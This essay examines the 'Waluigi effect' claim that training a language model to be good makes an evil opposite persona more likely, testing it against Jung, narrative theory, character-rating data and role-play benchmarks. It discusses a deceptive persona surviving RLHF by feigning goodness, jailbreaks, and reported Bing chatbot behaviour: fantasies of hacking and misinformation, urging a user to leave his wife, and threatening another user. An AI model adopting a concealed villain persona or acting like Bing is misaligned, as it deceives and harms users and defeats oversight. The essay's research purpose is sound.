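Jung's idea that suppressed traits survive is easy to accept for language models. They read a great deal of malicious writing in pre-training, and the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o shows that at least one of them kept a usable representation of it. Post-training can also fairly be described as "holding down" these traits, since it lowers the probability of replies that raters dislike. But Jung's idea that suppressed traits grow has no obvious counterpart. Training a model to make an insult less probable does not store the insult up. After training, the model's internal numbers normally stay fixed and only the text changes during a conversation, so tension would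 not build up over years of use.

Researchers could still test whether the shadow grows during training by saving copies of a model at intervals and trying the same jailbreak on each. On Jung's account, the jailbreak should work more easily on later copies, which have had more training in kindness.

Researchers could also test whether the risk of a heel turn rises within a conversation. Good behaviour makes a concealed villain less likely and may leave the risk of a heel turn unchanged, but Jung's account requires that risk to rise. If the risk started at 1 in 100,000 and rose by another 1 in 100,000 with each line, the probability of a turn would be about 5% within 100 lines and 99% within 1,000. With a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per line, it would be about 10% and 63%.

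A rising risk would not prove repression, however, because long conversations also leave the developers' opening instructions further behind and may push them out of the context window.

Jung's point about correction applies better to language models, because developers can correct only the behaviour that appears during training. Nardo argues similarly that RLHF will fail to remove a character who is only pretending to be good, since the pretender gives the answers that raters want and is never penalised. This argument doesn't depend on pressure building up, but it also doesn't explain why the surviving trait should be the opposite of the trained one, because any trait that stayed hidden during training would survive just as well.

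On a weaker reading, the model merely imitates texts that follow Jung's pattern, without having anything like a psyche. These texts include novels, films and self-help books in which a mild man suppresses his anger until he loses control.

If the weaker reading is right, the effect should appear in a base model, which nobody has trained to be kind, and it should be stronger when the model continues a psychological novel than when it continues a repair manual. Signs of repression should also matter more than virtue, so "he never let himself get angry" should raise the probability of an outburst much more than "he was seldom angry". A prompt that describes an assistant as kind would then be fairly safe, but one that dwells on what the assistant must never let itself do would be riskier.

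### Can "practically always" be refuted?

Jung claimed that an extreme, one-sided conscious attitude practically always builds up an unconscious opposite that eventually breaks through. This should be false if enough one-sided people stay that way until they die. But such people are hard to identify, because Jung didn't say how extreme the attitude must be or how long the reversal can take, and an observer can see little of the unconscious attitude before then.

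Jung also allowed exceptions to enantiodromia. The Jungian Center's *Jung on the Enantiodromia* quotes him calling the principle "unfailingly valid in personal affairs", but he exempted people who manage to separate themselves from the unconscious without repressing it. If a miser dies a miser, a defender of the theory can reply that he was not extreme enough, or that he had come to terms with his generous side. The Jungian Center's *Jung on One-Sidedness* shows that Jung considered some one-sidedness unavoidable in conscious life, so a defender can also count almost anyone who does change as a confirmation.

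Jung's historical examples cannot show whether extreme people are more likely to turn into their opposites, because he chose people who had already changed and left out those who hadn't. A fair test would identify extreme people in advance and follow them alongside moderate ones.

Such a test would also have to separate enantiodromia from ordinary change. Suppose psychologists score people on generosity, with 0 as the average and 1 as one standard deviation above it, and score them again ten years later. If the scores follow the usual bell curve and the two rounds have a correlation of 0.7, the chance that someone who first scored *x* later falls below average is

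P(later score < 0 | *x*) = Φ(−0.7*x* / √(1 − 0.7²))

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For a person who first scored 1, the chance is about 16%. For a person who scored 3 it is under 0.2%. Very generous people do drift back towards the average, but they are the least likely to end up stingy. Jung's principle implies that they should be the most likely, so the two accounts disagree about something that psychologists could measure.

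Many psychologists who wanted purely scientific explanations found Jung's mixture of psychology and religion hard to accept. Even the Jungian analyst Michael Fordham concluded that no single definition covers what Jung meant by the shadow. He recommended the concept as a metaphor that helps to organise observations from different fields. A therapist may find such a metaphor useful even if it doesn't predict which patients will change.

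The best-known laboratory finding that resembles Jung's idea concerns suppressed thoughts. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear for five minutes. When later invited to think of it, these people did so more often than people who had been free to think of it from the start. Suppression can therefore backfire, but the same thought returned, a few minutes later, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that a person's character turns into its opposite.

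### One-sided, or just unbelievable?

Jung's principle, applied to stories, implies that the more one-sided a character's description is, the more likely a reversal becomes. Researchers can test this with a language model. They could write three openings about the same village doctor that give her two, five and ten virtues respectively, and no faults. A base model would continue each opening many times, and readers would count the continuations in which she becomes or proves to be the opposite of her description. The researchers would need about 430 continuations of each opening to reliably distinguish a reversal rate of 5% from one of 10%.

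The longer descriptions would need controls of the same length made up of neutral facts, in case length alone affects the results. The experiment should also include a doctor who has only vices. Enantiodromia works in both directions, so she should reform about as often as the good doctor turns bad.

If reversals did become more common, Nardo's account of Jane and her IQ of 9,000 would offer a rival explanation, in which absurd praise leads the model to treat the text as fiction. The chance that a praised character makes a mistake then blends the rates for fiction and for fact:

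P(mistake | praise) = P(fiction | praise) × P(mistake | fiction) + P(fact | praise) × P(mistake | fact)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such characters answer wrongly 30% of the time in bad fiction and 5% of the time elsewhere. If modest praise for Alice makes bad fiction 20% likely and Jane's IQ of 9,000 makes it 90% likely, Alice errs 10% of the time and Jane 27.5%. According to Nardo, adding a sentence that vouches for the story's truth would not make Jane more reliable, because that sentence is also part of the text, and a model that assigns a low probability to an IQ of 9,000 can also assign a low probability to the sentence being true.

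This account doesn't require an opposite. Jane is the sort of character who invents gadgets but cannot recite a correct blueprint for one, not someone who is secretly stupid or dishonest. The account also predicts that believable praise helps and only unbelievable praise hurts, whereas Jung's principle predicts trouble from any extreme one-sidedness, however believable.

An experiment could separate Jung's pattern from Nardo's account of Jane by varying a character's believability and balance independently. A hospice nurse who has never raised her voice to a patient is believable but one-sided, while a 9,000-year-old wizard who is wise, lazy and bad with money is balanced but unbelievable. If the nurse turns cruel more often than an ordinary nurse does, that favours Jung's pattern. If the wizard gets the capital of France wrong and the nurse stays kind, that favours Nardo's account.

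### Bing's shadow self

A famous conversation about an AI's hidden side took place in the same month as Janus's tweets. Microsoft announced its new Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, and on 16 February the *New York Times* published a column by its technology writer Kevin Roose about two hours he had spent talking to it. According to Fortune (2023), the transcript begins with small talk about whether the chatbot would like to see images. Bing wrote that it was not stressed, but that inappropriate requests made it "sad and angry", such as those for jokes about people's religion or disability, which it refused.

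In an interview published by The Ringer (2023), Roose recalled asking Bing which abilities it wished it had and discussing limits that it "chafed against". He then brought up Jung, explaining that everyone has a dark part containing secret desires, which people repress and hide from the world, and asked Bing about its own.

Roose (2023) recounts in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that Bing, after some prodding, described what it would think if it had a shadow self. The dark fantasies it described included hacking computers and spreading misinformation, and it said it wanted to break its makers' rules and become human. Later it sent messages declaring love for Roose and urging him to leave his wife.

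The fantasies are weak evidence that the model produced an opposite spontaneously, because Roose's question already contained one, as a request to speak as an "evil twin" does. He had told the model that a shadow is dark, secret and repressed, so a competent answer had to list dark secrets, and the obvious ones for an assistant are the things its rules forbid. The answer also follows Roose's description more closely than Jung's, in which the shadow is mostly awkward and partly childlike.

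Bing's dark answer to Roose's question is weak evidence that it had learned to expect an evil opposite. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that it had. If the model would give a dark answer 95% of the time with that expectation and 90% of the time without it, then by Bayes' rule the answer raises the reader's 30% only to 31%. Now suppose that Bing responded to requests for a packing list with dark fantasies in 2% of conversations with the expectation and 0.1% without it. One such reply would raise the 30% to about 90%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a dark reply is weaker evidence when the question prompts it.

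The declaration of love is harder to attribute to the question, since Roose wrote that it came "out of nowhere". But adoration is hardly the opposite of helpfulness, and the declaration came late in a long, personal conversation, the kind that science fiction often turns into a romance.

Other users met hostility without discussing Jung. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists his own post of 15 February, the day before Roose's column. The post's title quotes Bing's promise not to harm a user unless the user harmed it first. According to Fortune (2023), an earlier version of the chatbot had been hostile to a user in India named Gupta months before. It called him alone and powerless and insisted that nobody would believe his complaint. When he raised the possibility of sharing screenshots, it called the attempt futile.

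These exchanges are better evidence than Roose's conversation that Bing could turn hostile without being invited to play a dark character. But they read like online quarrels, and a model trained on many quarrels could continue one without having learned any rule about virtue and its opposite. To find out whether the instructions to be good contributed, Microsoft would have had to run the same model on the same opening messages with and without those instructions, and count how often each version became hostile to the user.

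## Villains written as the hero's opposite

Jung's opposite forms inside one person, whereas the opposite in a pair of characters is a separate character, usually the villain. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* appeals to structuralist narratology to support the claim that readers can guess such a villain from the hero, as with Cruella De Vil. The best-known structuralists wrote a great deal about opposition, but they seldom meant that one character's personality is the reverse of another's.

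### Propp, Lévi-Strauss and Greimas

The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp compared a hundred fairy tales in *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928) and found that the same events recur in the same order, carried out by different characters. He listed 31 such events, which he called functions, and grouped them into seven roles. The villain, who may be a dragon, a witch or a stepmother, does the harm that sends the hero off, fights him and chases him. Propp treated looks, age and temperament as variable details, so a timid boy and a boastful soldier may face the same dragon. Some of his tales start with a lack, such as the hero having no bride, and a few of those have no villain.

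In "The Structural Study of Myth" (1955), the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss put opposites at the centre of his theory, but these opposites are ideas rather than characters. In his reading of the Oedipus myth, one group of episodes overvalues family ties and another undervalues them. Oedipus appears in both groups, since he marries his mother in the first and kills his father in the second.

A. J. Greimas, a linguist working in France, reduced Propp's roles to six in *Structural Semantics* (1966) and arranged them in pairs. A subject wants an object, a sender sets the quest for the benefit of a receiver, and a helper assists the quest while an opponent hinders it. The hero is normally the subject and is therefore paired with the object, while the opponent is paired with the helper. The opponent doesn't have to be a person. It can also be a storm or the hero's own cowardice.

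A reader who had learned only this much would expect something to obstruct the hero, but would have no reason to expect the obstacle to be cruel just because the hero is kind.

### Three stories

Inversion sometimes works very well. In Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life* (1946), George Bailey runs a small building and loan company that helps poor families buy decent houses. He is generous and popular, with four children and no money. Reversing those traits produces a rich, greedy, friendless man without a family, which fairly describes Henry Potter, the banker who owns much of the town. But to arrive at Potter, the viewer has to leave some traits unchanged, because both men are stubborn and lend money in the same town. When George comes to beg for help, Potter reminds him that he once called Potter a warped, frustrated old man, and asks whether George is anything but a warped, frustrated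 young one. The insult hurts because George did give up his plans.

J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort have a lot in common. Both are orphans who grew up unhappily among people without magic, both can talk to snakes, and their wands contain feathers from the same phoenix. The hat that assigns new pupils to the school's houses considers putting Harry in Slytherin, Voldemort's old house, but Harry asks it not to. His headmaster later tells him that this choice is what makes him different from Voldemort. Inverting Harry's life story would produce a boy with doting parents, plenty of presents and no magic. That describes Harry's cousin Dudley, who is a bully but not the main villain.

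Hayao Miyazaki's *My Neighbour Totoro* (1988) has a brave, kind and responsible heroine, Satsuki, but no cowardly or cruel villain to match her. She and her sister Mei move to the country with their father while their mother is in hospital. The neighbours are helpful and the forest spirits are friendly. The crisis comes when the hospital postpones the mother's visit home and Mei gets lost trying to walk to her. In Greimas's terms, the opponents are the mother's illness and the long road to the hospital.

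Writers' manuals do not always recommend making the villain the hero's opposite. According to the TV Tropes entry on her guide *45 Master Characters*, Victoria Schmidt describes what each type of hero wants and fears, then creates a villainous version by taking the character "a bit too far". A protective mother, for example, might become a smothering one as her protectiveness grows.

### Which traits flip?

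"The opposite of the hero" does not identify a character until somebody says which traits change. Nardo's post contains a good illustration. It describes a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its direction and strength. ChatGPT's list begins with polite +0.8, politically liberal +0.4, racist −0.7, smart +0.3 and deceitful −0.2. Nardo, however, uses the list to argue that specifying a character's opposite takes little extra information once the character has been specified.

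Reversing every trait in that list gives someone rude, conservative, racist, rather stupid and slightly deceitful, who would be bad at conspiring. The chatbot that worries safety researchers is polite, clever and deceitful, which means reversing only the last trait. There are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to reverse at least one of five traits, and only one of them reverses all five. Reversing everything takes a single instruction, whereas reversing an arbitrary selection from *n* traits takes up to *n* yes-or-no decisions. That is still little information compared with the traits themselves, so Nardo's point that an opposite is easy to specify still holds. But the full reversal is easier to specify than a partial one, which favours the inept conspirator over the competent one, unless the model has already learned from stories which traits villains keep.

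Some traits have more than one opposite. Greimas's later work distinguishes the contrary of a trait from its absence. The contrary of love is hate, and the absence of love is indifference. A devoted father's opposite could be a man who torments his children or one who ignores them.

### Ratings of 2,000 characters

In *Archetypometrics, a Pragmateia*, Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues measured how characters differ, using data from an online personality quiz. Participants had given more than 72 million ratings, using a 101-position slider to place 2,000 characters from 341 films, television series and books on 464 scales such as kind–cruel and quitter–persistent. The researchers then used singular value decomposition to find the few combinations of traits along which the characters vary most.

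*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest dimension, from Fool to Hero, accounts for 24.4% of the total variation. It covers being lazy or diligent, incompetent or competent, and helpless or resourceful. The second, from Angel to Demon, accounts for 20.4% and covers being forgiving or vengeful, humble or arrogant, and kind or cruel. A third, from Traditionalist to Adventurer, accounts for 14.6%, and the next three together account for about 15%.

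On this evidence, a hero's opposite is a fool and a villain's is an angel. *Ousiometrics* (2021), which draws on the same ratings, states that heroes and demons are "not opposites" and lie at right angles. The right angle alone proves little, because singular value decomposition always returns perpendicular dimensions. The way traits grouped together is more informative. If stories mostly set able, kind heroes against inept, cruel villains, one dimension running from the first type to the second should have dominated, but ability and malice came out as separate dimensions.

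Write a character as a pair (*p*, *d*), where *p* is power and *d* is danger. A hero who is both capable and kind is then (+1, −1), which *Ousiometrics* calls a Paragon. The Paragon has three possible opposites:

| What flips | Result (*p*, *d*) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Danger only | (+1, +1) | Dominator |
| Power only | (−1, −1) | Innocent |
| Both | (−1, +1) | Wretch |

Only the Dominator would seriously challenge the Paragon, and the Dominator shares half of the hero's traits. Villains can share other traits with heroes too. *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (2026) found that characters who lean towards Hero and those who lean towards Demon both score as more masculine than average, so reversing a typical hero's masculinity would be a poor way to predict the villain's.

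These ratings compare every character with every other, and a particular hero might still have an unusually opposite enemy. The same data would allow a direct check on pairs. Researchers give each character a list of standardised trait scores and compute

similarity(*u*, *v*) = Σ *uᵢvᵢ*

where *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the two characters' scores on trait *i*. With each list scaled to length 1, identical characters get 1, exact opposites get −1 and unrelated ones get about 0. Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Buffy versus Bella*, used this method on the heroines of two vampire stories, *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* and *Twilight*. Buffy is sporty, outgoing, resourceful and dominant, and Bella is bookish, withdrawn, helpless and submissive. They agree on being protagonists and on caring more about love than money. A long list of opposed traits does not make either of them a villain. Overall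 they come out as nearly unrelated, since Bella's similarity to the characters who most resemble Buffy averages −0.11.

Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for every hero and villain who share a story, but a rough substitute exists for Harry Potter and Voldemort. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) reports the scores of a language model that answered a personality questionnaire as famous heroes and villains. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the exact opposite of a score *x* is 6 − *x*.

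| Trait | Harry Potter | Exact inversion | Voldemort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.43 | 1.57 | 1.28 |
| Neuroticism | 2.25 | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| Extraversion | 3.31 | 2.69 | 2.60 |
| Openness | 4.35 | 1.65 | 4.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.19 | 1.81 | 3.97 |

Three of Voldemort's traits are almost exactly the opposite of Harry's, but he is as curious as Harry and nearly as hard-working. Other villains do not fit this pattern. Hannibal Lecter scored 2.59 on agreeableness, well below any of the heroes, but he was as calm as they were, and his 4.51 for conscientiousness equals Gandhi's. These scores are the model's impressions of characters who are widely written about online, and its answers for Voldemort varied far more from run to run than its answers for Harry.

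Older research looks for character types in the texts themselves. In 2013 David Bamman, Brendan O'Connor and Noah Smith grouped film characters from 42,306 Wikipedia plot summaries by what the characters do, what others do to them and which words describe them. The next year, Bamman, Smith and Ted Underwood extended the approach to about 15,000 novels. According to *Understanding Actors and Evaluating Personae with Gaussian Embeddings* (2018), they checked the film results using characters who recur in sequels and remakes, along with fans' examples of tropes, and the novel results using 29 hypotheses from a literary scholar about which characters resemble each other.

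Both studies measure resemblance across works, such as how alike the corrupt executives in two films are, so they cannot show whether a villain's traits depend on the hero's. They do suggest another reason why readers guess villains so easily. If villains resemble each other, a reader can predict greed and cruelty from the word "villain" alone.

### How well models play villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can play villains. They took a large collection of scenes from novels and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each character to one of four moral levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. They give Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* as an example of a paragon and Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king in *Game of Thrones*, as an example of a villain.

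Of the 54,591 characterisations, 23.6% were paragons and only 2.6% were villains, or about nine paragons for each villain. This is evidence against the idea that every virtuous character comes with an evil one, but it doesn't refute it. A villain may threaten the hero throughout a novel but appear in person in only two scenes, and Gemini may have classed many antagonists as egoists, who made up 27.5%.

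For the test, the researchers picked 200 characters from each level. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and supplied a profile and a scene. Another model then looked for lapses in character and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the severities, *D*ₘ is the worst single one and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks ten times, with two lapses of severity 4, gets 5 − 4 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.1.

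Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop comes between the flawed good characters and the egoists, so the models had trouble with selfish characters, not only malicious ones. On villains, GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, scored highest at 2.96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.48, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored lowest at 2.33. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score of any model on flawed good characters, 3.37, but scored only 2.56 on villains.

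Among villains' traits, the models lost the most points on hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. One scene pits Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, against Erawan, a paranoid king whose tower she wants to enter. In the original, she changes shape to seduce him. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls Erawan an arrogant fool and he threatens to send her back in pieces. In GLM-4.6's version, they smile and probe each other for weaknesses.

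Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness and so might make a model bad at playing liars. This is plausible, and it would explain why the models tend to play villains as angry instead of scheming. But some of their results don't fit it well. Models lost more points for "loyal" than for "cruel", even when the loyal character was a paragon (3.43 against 3.33 for cruel villains), and no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 also played villains worse than any version of Claude, the family that Yi and colleagues single out for its strong safety training. Most importantly, they did not compare the same model before and after safety training.

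Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared how well language models play moral and immoral characters in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote profiles in a standard format for 211 characters, about half from well-known works and half newly invented, and GPT-4o classified 106 as moral and 105 as immoral. Five open models played the characters in interviews and group scenes. Whether a character was famous made almost no difference to the scores. Every model scored lower with immoral characters on both tests, by 0.20 to 0.35 points on the interviews' five-point scale and by 5.9 to 9.2 points on the scenes. Average scene scores for moral characters ranged from about 25 to 45.

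To isolate the effect of preference training, the stage in which developers push a model towards replies that people prefer, researchers compared versions of OLMo-3.1, a 32-billion-parameter open model, from before and after it. In group scenes, the gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.53 points to 7.63. The largest change was in fidelity to the character's profile, which rose slightly for moral characters, from 15.88 to 16.67, and fell for immoral ones, from 13.44 to 7.01.

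Training explains part of the problem, since about 40% of the final gap appeared during preference training. The rest was already present in the earlier version of OLMo, but that version had learned to follow instructions from sample conversations, which may have taught it to be polite. A base model would be the proper starting point. Jun and colleagues also point out that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to write. But lack of skill can't fully explain the gap, because Qwen3-8B's fidelity to immoral characters more than doubled, from 6.39 to 14.38, when they amplified the influence of the immoral parts of the profile on its output without any further training.

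Preference training made OLMo worse at playing immoral characters on request, the opposite of what the Waluigi effect predicts. But the result covers only open requests with a detailed profile, and a model that plays a villain badly could still give a user harmful advice.

### Testing inversion directly

Testing whether a model inverts a hero's traits when it writes the villain would take little work. Researchers could describe a hero, ask a model to sketch the antagonist, and have readers who have not seen the hero score the antagonist on the same traits. No published study seems to have done this. The closest is an experiment in which Jun and colleagues rewrote character profiles towards the opposite morality. Turning a moral character immoral cut the scores for group scenes by about 20 points, and the reverse raised them by less than 4. But the researchers chose what to flip, so the results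 cannot show what a model would flip by itself.

The experiment needs heroes who differ, because a cruel villain opposite a kind hero could just be a typical villain. For any trait *t*, the useful quantity is

inversion(*t*) = P(villain lacks *t* | hero has *t*) − P(villain lacks *t* | hero lacks *t*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the villains written for kind heroes are unkind, as are 90% of those written for unkind heroes. Inversion on kindness is then only 5 percentage points, even though nearly every kind hero has an unkind villain. Suppose also that 60% of bookish heroes get a villain who never reads, compared with 30% of heroes who never read. Inversion is then 30 points on a trait with no moral content, and about 40 sketches for each kind of hero would usually be enough to detect it. Nardo's claim implies sizeable inversion on many traits, whereas most values should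 be near zero if a villain is only a role in the plot, as Propp thought.

A prompt that asks for an antagonist can't show whether a virtuous hero makes a villain more probable. To test that, researchers would have to give a base model an opening with only the hero and count how often an enemy appears. A post-trained chatbot would be a poor substitute because it may favor virtuous characters. In *PERSONAWEAVER*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.5 invent characters for ten settings, some realistic and some fantastical, then asked each character whether it agreed with ordinary moral rules, and the characters overwhelmingly did. When asked for a broad range of moral outlooks, the two GPT models still mostly invented people who valued things like compassion, duty and solidarity.

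## Heel turns, redemptions and concealed villains

In *It's a Wonderful Life*, Henry Potter stays greedy and George Bailey stays generous. In other stories a good character goes bad (a heel turn), a villain reforms, or a friend proves to have been an enemy from the start. A heel turn and the exposure of a concealed villain can look identical when they happen, because in both a trusted character does something wicked. The reader has to judge which it was from what came before.

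### A change of side that a promoter plans

In professional wrestling, the company decides in advance who wins and who plays which part. The heroes are "faces", short for "babyfaces", and the villains are "heels", so a hero who becomes a villain makes a "heel turn". According to *Face–Heel Turn*, a page on TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalogue plot devices, wrestling magazines report changes of side nearly as often as matches.

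In 1987 the World Wrestling Federation turned André the Giant against his friend Hulk Hogan, its champion, to set up a match between them. TV Tropes records that Hogan wept at the betrayal. André remained a heel, or villain, until 1990, when his manager slapped him after he lost a title match and he left the ring as a hero.

The scriptwriter, called the booker, turns a wrestler from hero to villain or back because the company needs a new opponent or a bored audience needs a surprise. According to TV Tropes, a heel turn often comes just before a jump in a wrestler's popularity, and many who turn heel stay heels for the rest of their careers. If the reasons for a turn are too weak, fans reject it and the wrestler soon turns back. The schedule of big matches is a better guide to the next turn than how kindly a wrestler has behaved.

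In a redemption turn, a villain becomes good. Dr Seuss's Grinch steals a village's Christmas presents, then brings them back when his heart grows. According to TV Tropes, writers like this plot because it turns a villain into an edgier hero, supports the belief that people are good underneath, and saves a worthy opponent from a wasteful death.

Prince Hans is the concealed villain of Disney's *Frozen* (2013). He courts Princess Anna, looks after her kingdom while she is away, and then leaves her to die because he wants the throne. TV Tropes lists characters like him under *Evil All Along*, separately from heel turns.

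### Reversal and recognition

Aristotle's *Poetics*, from the fourth century BCE, names two kinds of dramatic event that resemble these. One of them, reversal, is a swing of the action to its opposite through a probable or necessary chain of events. In his example from Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, a messenger tries to calm Oedipus's fear of marrying his mother by telling him that the couple who raised him were not his parents. The news leads Oedipus to discover that he has already married her.

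A recognition is a change from ignorance to knowledge that makes people friends or enemies. In the *Odyssey*, an old nurse washes a beggar's feet, feels a scar on his leg and realises he is her master, Odysseus.

The exposure of a concealed villain is what Aristotle called a recognition. In *Frozen*, for example, Anna learns something about Hans that was true all along. A reversal, for Aristotle, is a change of fortune, so a heel turn may cause one but isn't one itself. Oedipus ends the play blind and ruined, but he hasn't become a worse man. Aristotle wanted characters to be consistent, and he criticised Euripides' *Iphigenia in Aulis* because the girl who begs for her life is nothing like the girl who later volunteers to die. So his theory allows for the unmasked villain, but he treats a sudden change of character as a flaw in the writing.

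### Do good characters turn more often than bad ones?

A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argued that, in stories, a character who behaves well is more likely to have been deceitful all along or to become a villain than an antagonist is to turn good. This comparison groups concealed villains with heel turns. Another commenter said that more stories have bad characters pretending to be good than good characters pretending to be bad. LessWrong's entry on the effect lists "Evil All Along" among its causes but does not compare how often characters turn out to be bad with how often they turn out to be good.

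Others disagreed. One observed that redemption is common in superhero comics, and another thought that human stories tend towards happy endings. When a sceptic asked for three stories that begin with a villainous protagonist and end with a good one, someone named five, including *Megamind* and *Despicable Me*, and noted that several of the characters reformed after taking in a child. The sceptic had a point, though, because most reformed villains are antagonists like Darth Vader, whom a good protagonist wins over.

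TV Tropes calls the redemption turn "more common" than the heel turn. It describes a heel turn as harder to write convincingly, because a likeable hero needs a good deal of development before readers will accept the change. The site's editors read a great many examples, but they give no count for the comparison.

### What fan-made lists can count

García-Ortega, García-Sánchez and Merelo (2020), in *Tropes in films*, analysed the film entries on TV Tropes as of April 2020, which covered 12,567 films and 37,317 tropes. In their list of the fifty most common tropes, "Big Bad", the label for a story's chief villain, came third with 2,538 films, or about 20%. The heel turn, the redemption turn and "Evil All Along" were not on the list, whose last entry had 964 films, so fans had recorded each of them in at most 7.7% of the films. This doesn't show which of the three is the most common, but a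 researcher could count them in the full dataset.

Any such count would depend on which films fans chose to annotate and how thoroughly. García-Ortega and colleagues note that popular films have more tropes listed and older films have fewer. The average film had 83, while the James Bond page had 3,611. *Overview of PicTropes, a film trope dataset* (2018) leaves open whether heavily annotated films use more tropes or just have more fans looking for them. The best-documented films in 2020 were mostly superhero and space adventures, in which characters often change sides in both directions. Quiet films whose characters stay good throughout may have no page.

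The method of collection matters just as much. García-Ortega and colleagues compared their data with a 2016 snapshot from another database and concluded that 43 of the fifty most common entries in 2020 had not existed four years earlier. Those 43 include "Big Bad" and "Chekhov's Gun", the label for a detail planted early that matters later. Fans had been cataloguing both for years, so the older database probably missed them. The researchers also found that the wiki splits the examples of its most heavily used tropes across several pages, which an early version of their software had skipped. The examples of heel turns and redemptions are split this way, so software that skips those pages could make both look rare.

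Fans also list characters who change sides together with characters who only seem to. TV Tropes' *Face Heel Turn / Live-Action TV* opens with the thriller series *24* and its many moles, who were traitors before the audience met them. Another TV Tropes list includes Captain Renault in *Casablanca* as a redemption, though its editors admit that he may have been a good man waiting for his moment. Cady in *Mean Girls* turns nasty and then repents, so she counts as both a heel turn and a redemption. TV Tropes even counts a murder mystery as a double turn if the suspicious character proves innocent and the pleasant one guilty, although neither has changed.

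Plot summaries would be a better starting point than tags, because people write them even for films without devoted fans. A researcher could take the Wikipedia summaries that Bamman and colleagues used, record each character's apparent side at the beginning and actual side at the end, and note whether any difference came from a real change or a revelation. This record would still leave out minor characters, and summaries often reveal a concealed villain in the first sentence. But it would include the thousands of characters who never change sides, and they are needed to calculate how often characters do.

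### Why the number of turns misleads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of stories introduces 1,000 characters as good and 200 as bad.

| Introduced as | Characters | Change side | Rate | End good | End bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 950 | 50 |
| Bad | 200 | 40 | 20% | 40 | 160 |

In this collection, one in five bad characters turns good, but only one in twenty good characters turns bad. Turns to bad still outnumber turns to good, 50 to 40, because the collection has five times as many good characters as bad ones.

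Real fiction may be lopsided in the same way. In the scenes from novels that Yi and colleagues sorted by moral level, paragons outnumbered villains nine to one. If equal numbers of each changed sides, a villain would be nine times as likely to change as a paragon. If selfish characters also count as bad, and flawed but decent ones as good, the ratio falls to a little over two. The commenters' claim about rates therefore requires far more turns to bad than to good.

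The table also bears on the Waluigi effect. Of all 1,200 characters, 210 (17.5%) end up bad, but only 5% of those introduced as good do. Learning that a character is good should therefore make a reader less likely to expect that character to end up bad. A description of virtue would raise the probability of villainy only if good characters ended up bad more often than characters in general, and no plausible table of turns would show that. A model could still expect a good character to change because the text is a story, an expectation it would not have when reading a furniture catalogue.

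Nardo's argument that a chatbot, once turned, stays turned would need the 20% to be close to zero. One commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* reported an informal test in which ChatGPT continued a scenario about an entity called VAUNT. VAUNT often conquered the world by force, and in roughly half the runs it then became benevolent at around the thirtieth event. The commenter did not give the number of runs, and one prompt shows little about stories in general, but the model evidently can write a redemption readily.

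The chance of redemption also varies with the type of character. According to TV Tropes, popular villains are more likely to be redeemed, and the only woman in a group of villains is especially likely to change sides. A model that had learned these patterns would consider a witty henchwoman much more likely to change sides than a faceless warlord.

### What good behaviour should tell a reader

As a story goes on, a reader has to keep revising their guess about whether a pleasant character is really good. Suppose that, of the 50 characters who went bad in the invented collection, 30 were concealed villains and 20 really changed. A newly introduced character who seems good then has a 3% chance of being a concealed villain.

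One reply to *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* pointed out that authors who plan a twist usually leave at least some subtle clues. A line without a clue can therefore make the twist less likely. If concealed villains behaved exactly like good people until the unmasking, good behaviour would be no evidence either way, and the 3% would not change.

Let *q* be the chance that a concealed villain gives a clue in any one chapter, and *r* the chance that an honest character does something that looks like one. After *n* chapters without a clue,

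odds of villainy = starting odds × ((1 − *q*) / (1 − *r*))ⁿ

With *q* = 20% and *r* = 5%, ten clean chapters reduce the 3% to about 0.55%. A clue multiplies the odds by *q*/*r* = 4. A clue in the first chapter raises the 3% to 11%, but one after ten clean chapters raises the 0.55% only to about 2.2%, so the reader should still trust the character more than at the first meeting.

Not all authors give the audience fair clues, however. In *Frozen*, after Hans first meets Anna, he smiles fondly after her when she has gone and nobody is there to deceive. Viewers who later looked for clues could point to a line in his duet with Anna about searching for a place of his own, but the smile is evidence of sincerity. Authors also have a reason to keep clues faint. TV Tropes warns that too much foreshadowing produces an "Obvious Judas", a traitor whom everyone spots early.

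If 10 of the 30 concealed villains have authors who plant no clues, further good behaviour can't rule those 10 out, so the probability of villainy falls from 3% and levels off at about 1%. Another commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* expected something similar, with confidence in a character's goodness starting at 50% and levelling off at perhaps 80%. That would require a quarter of the pretenders never to give themselves away.

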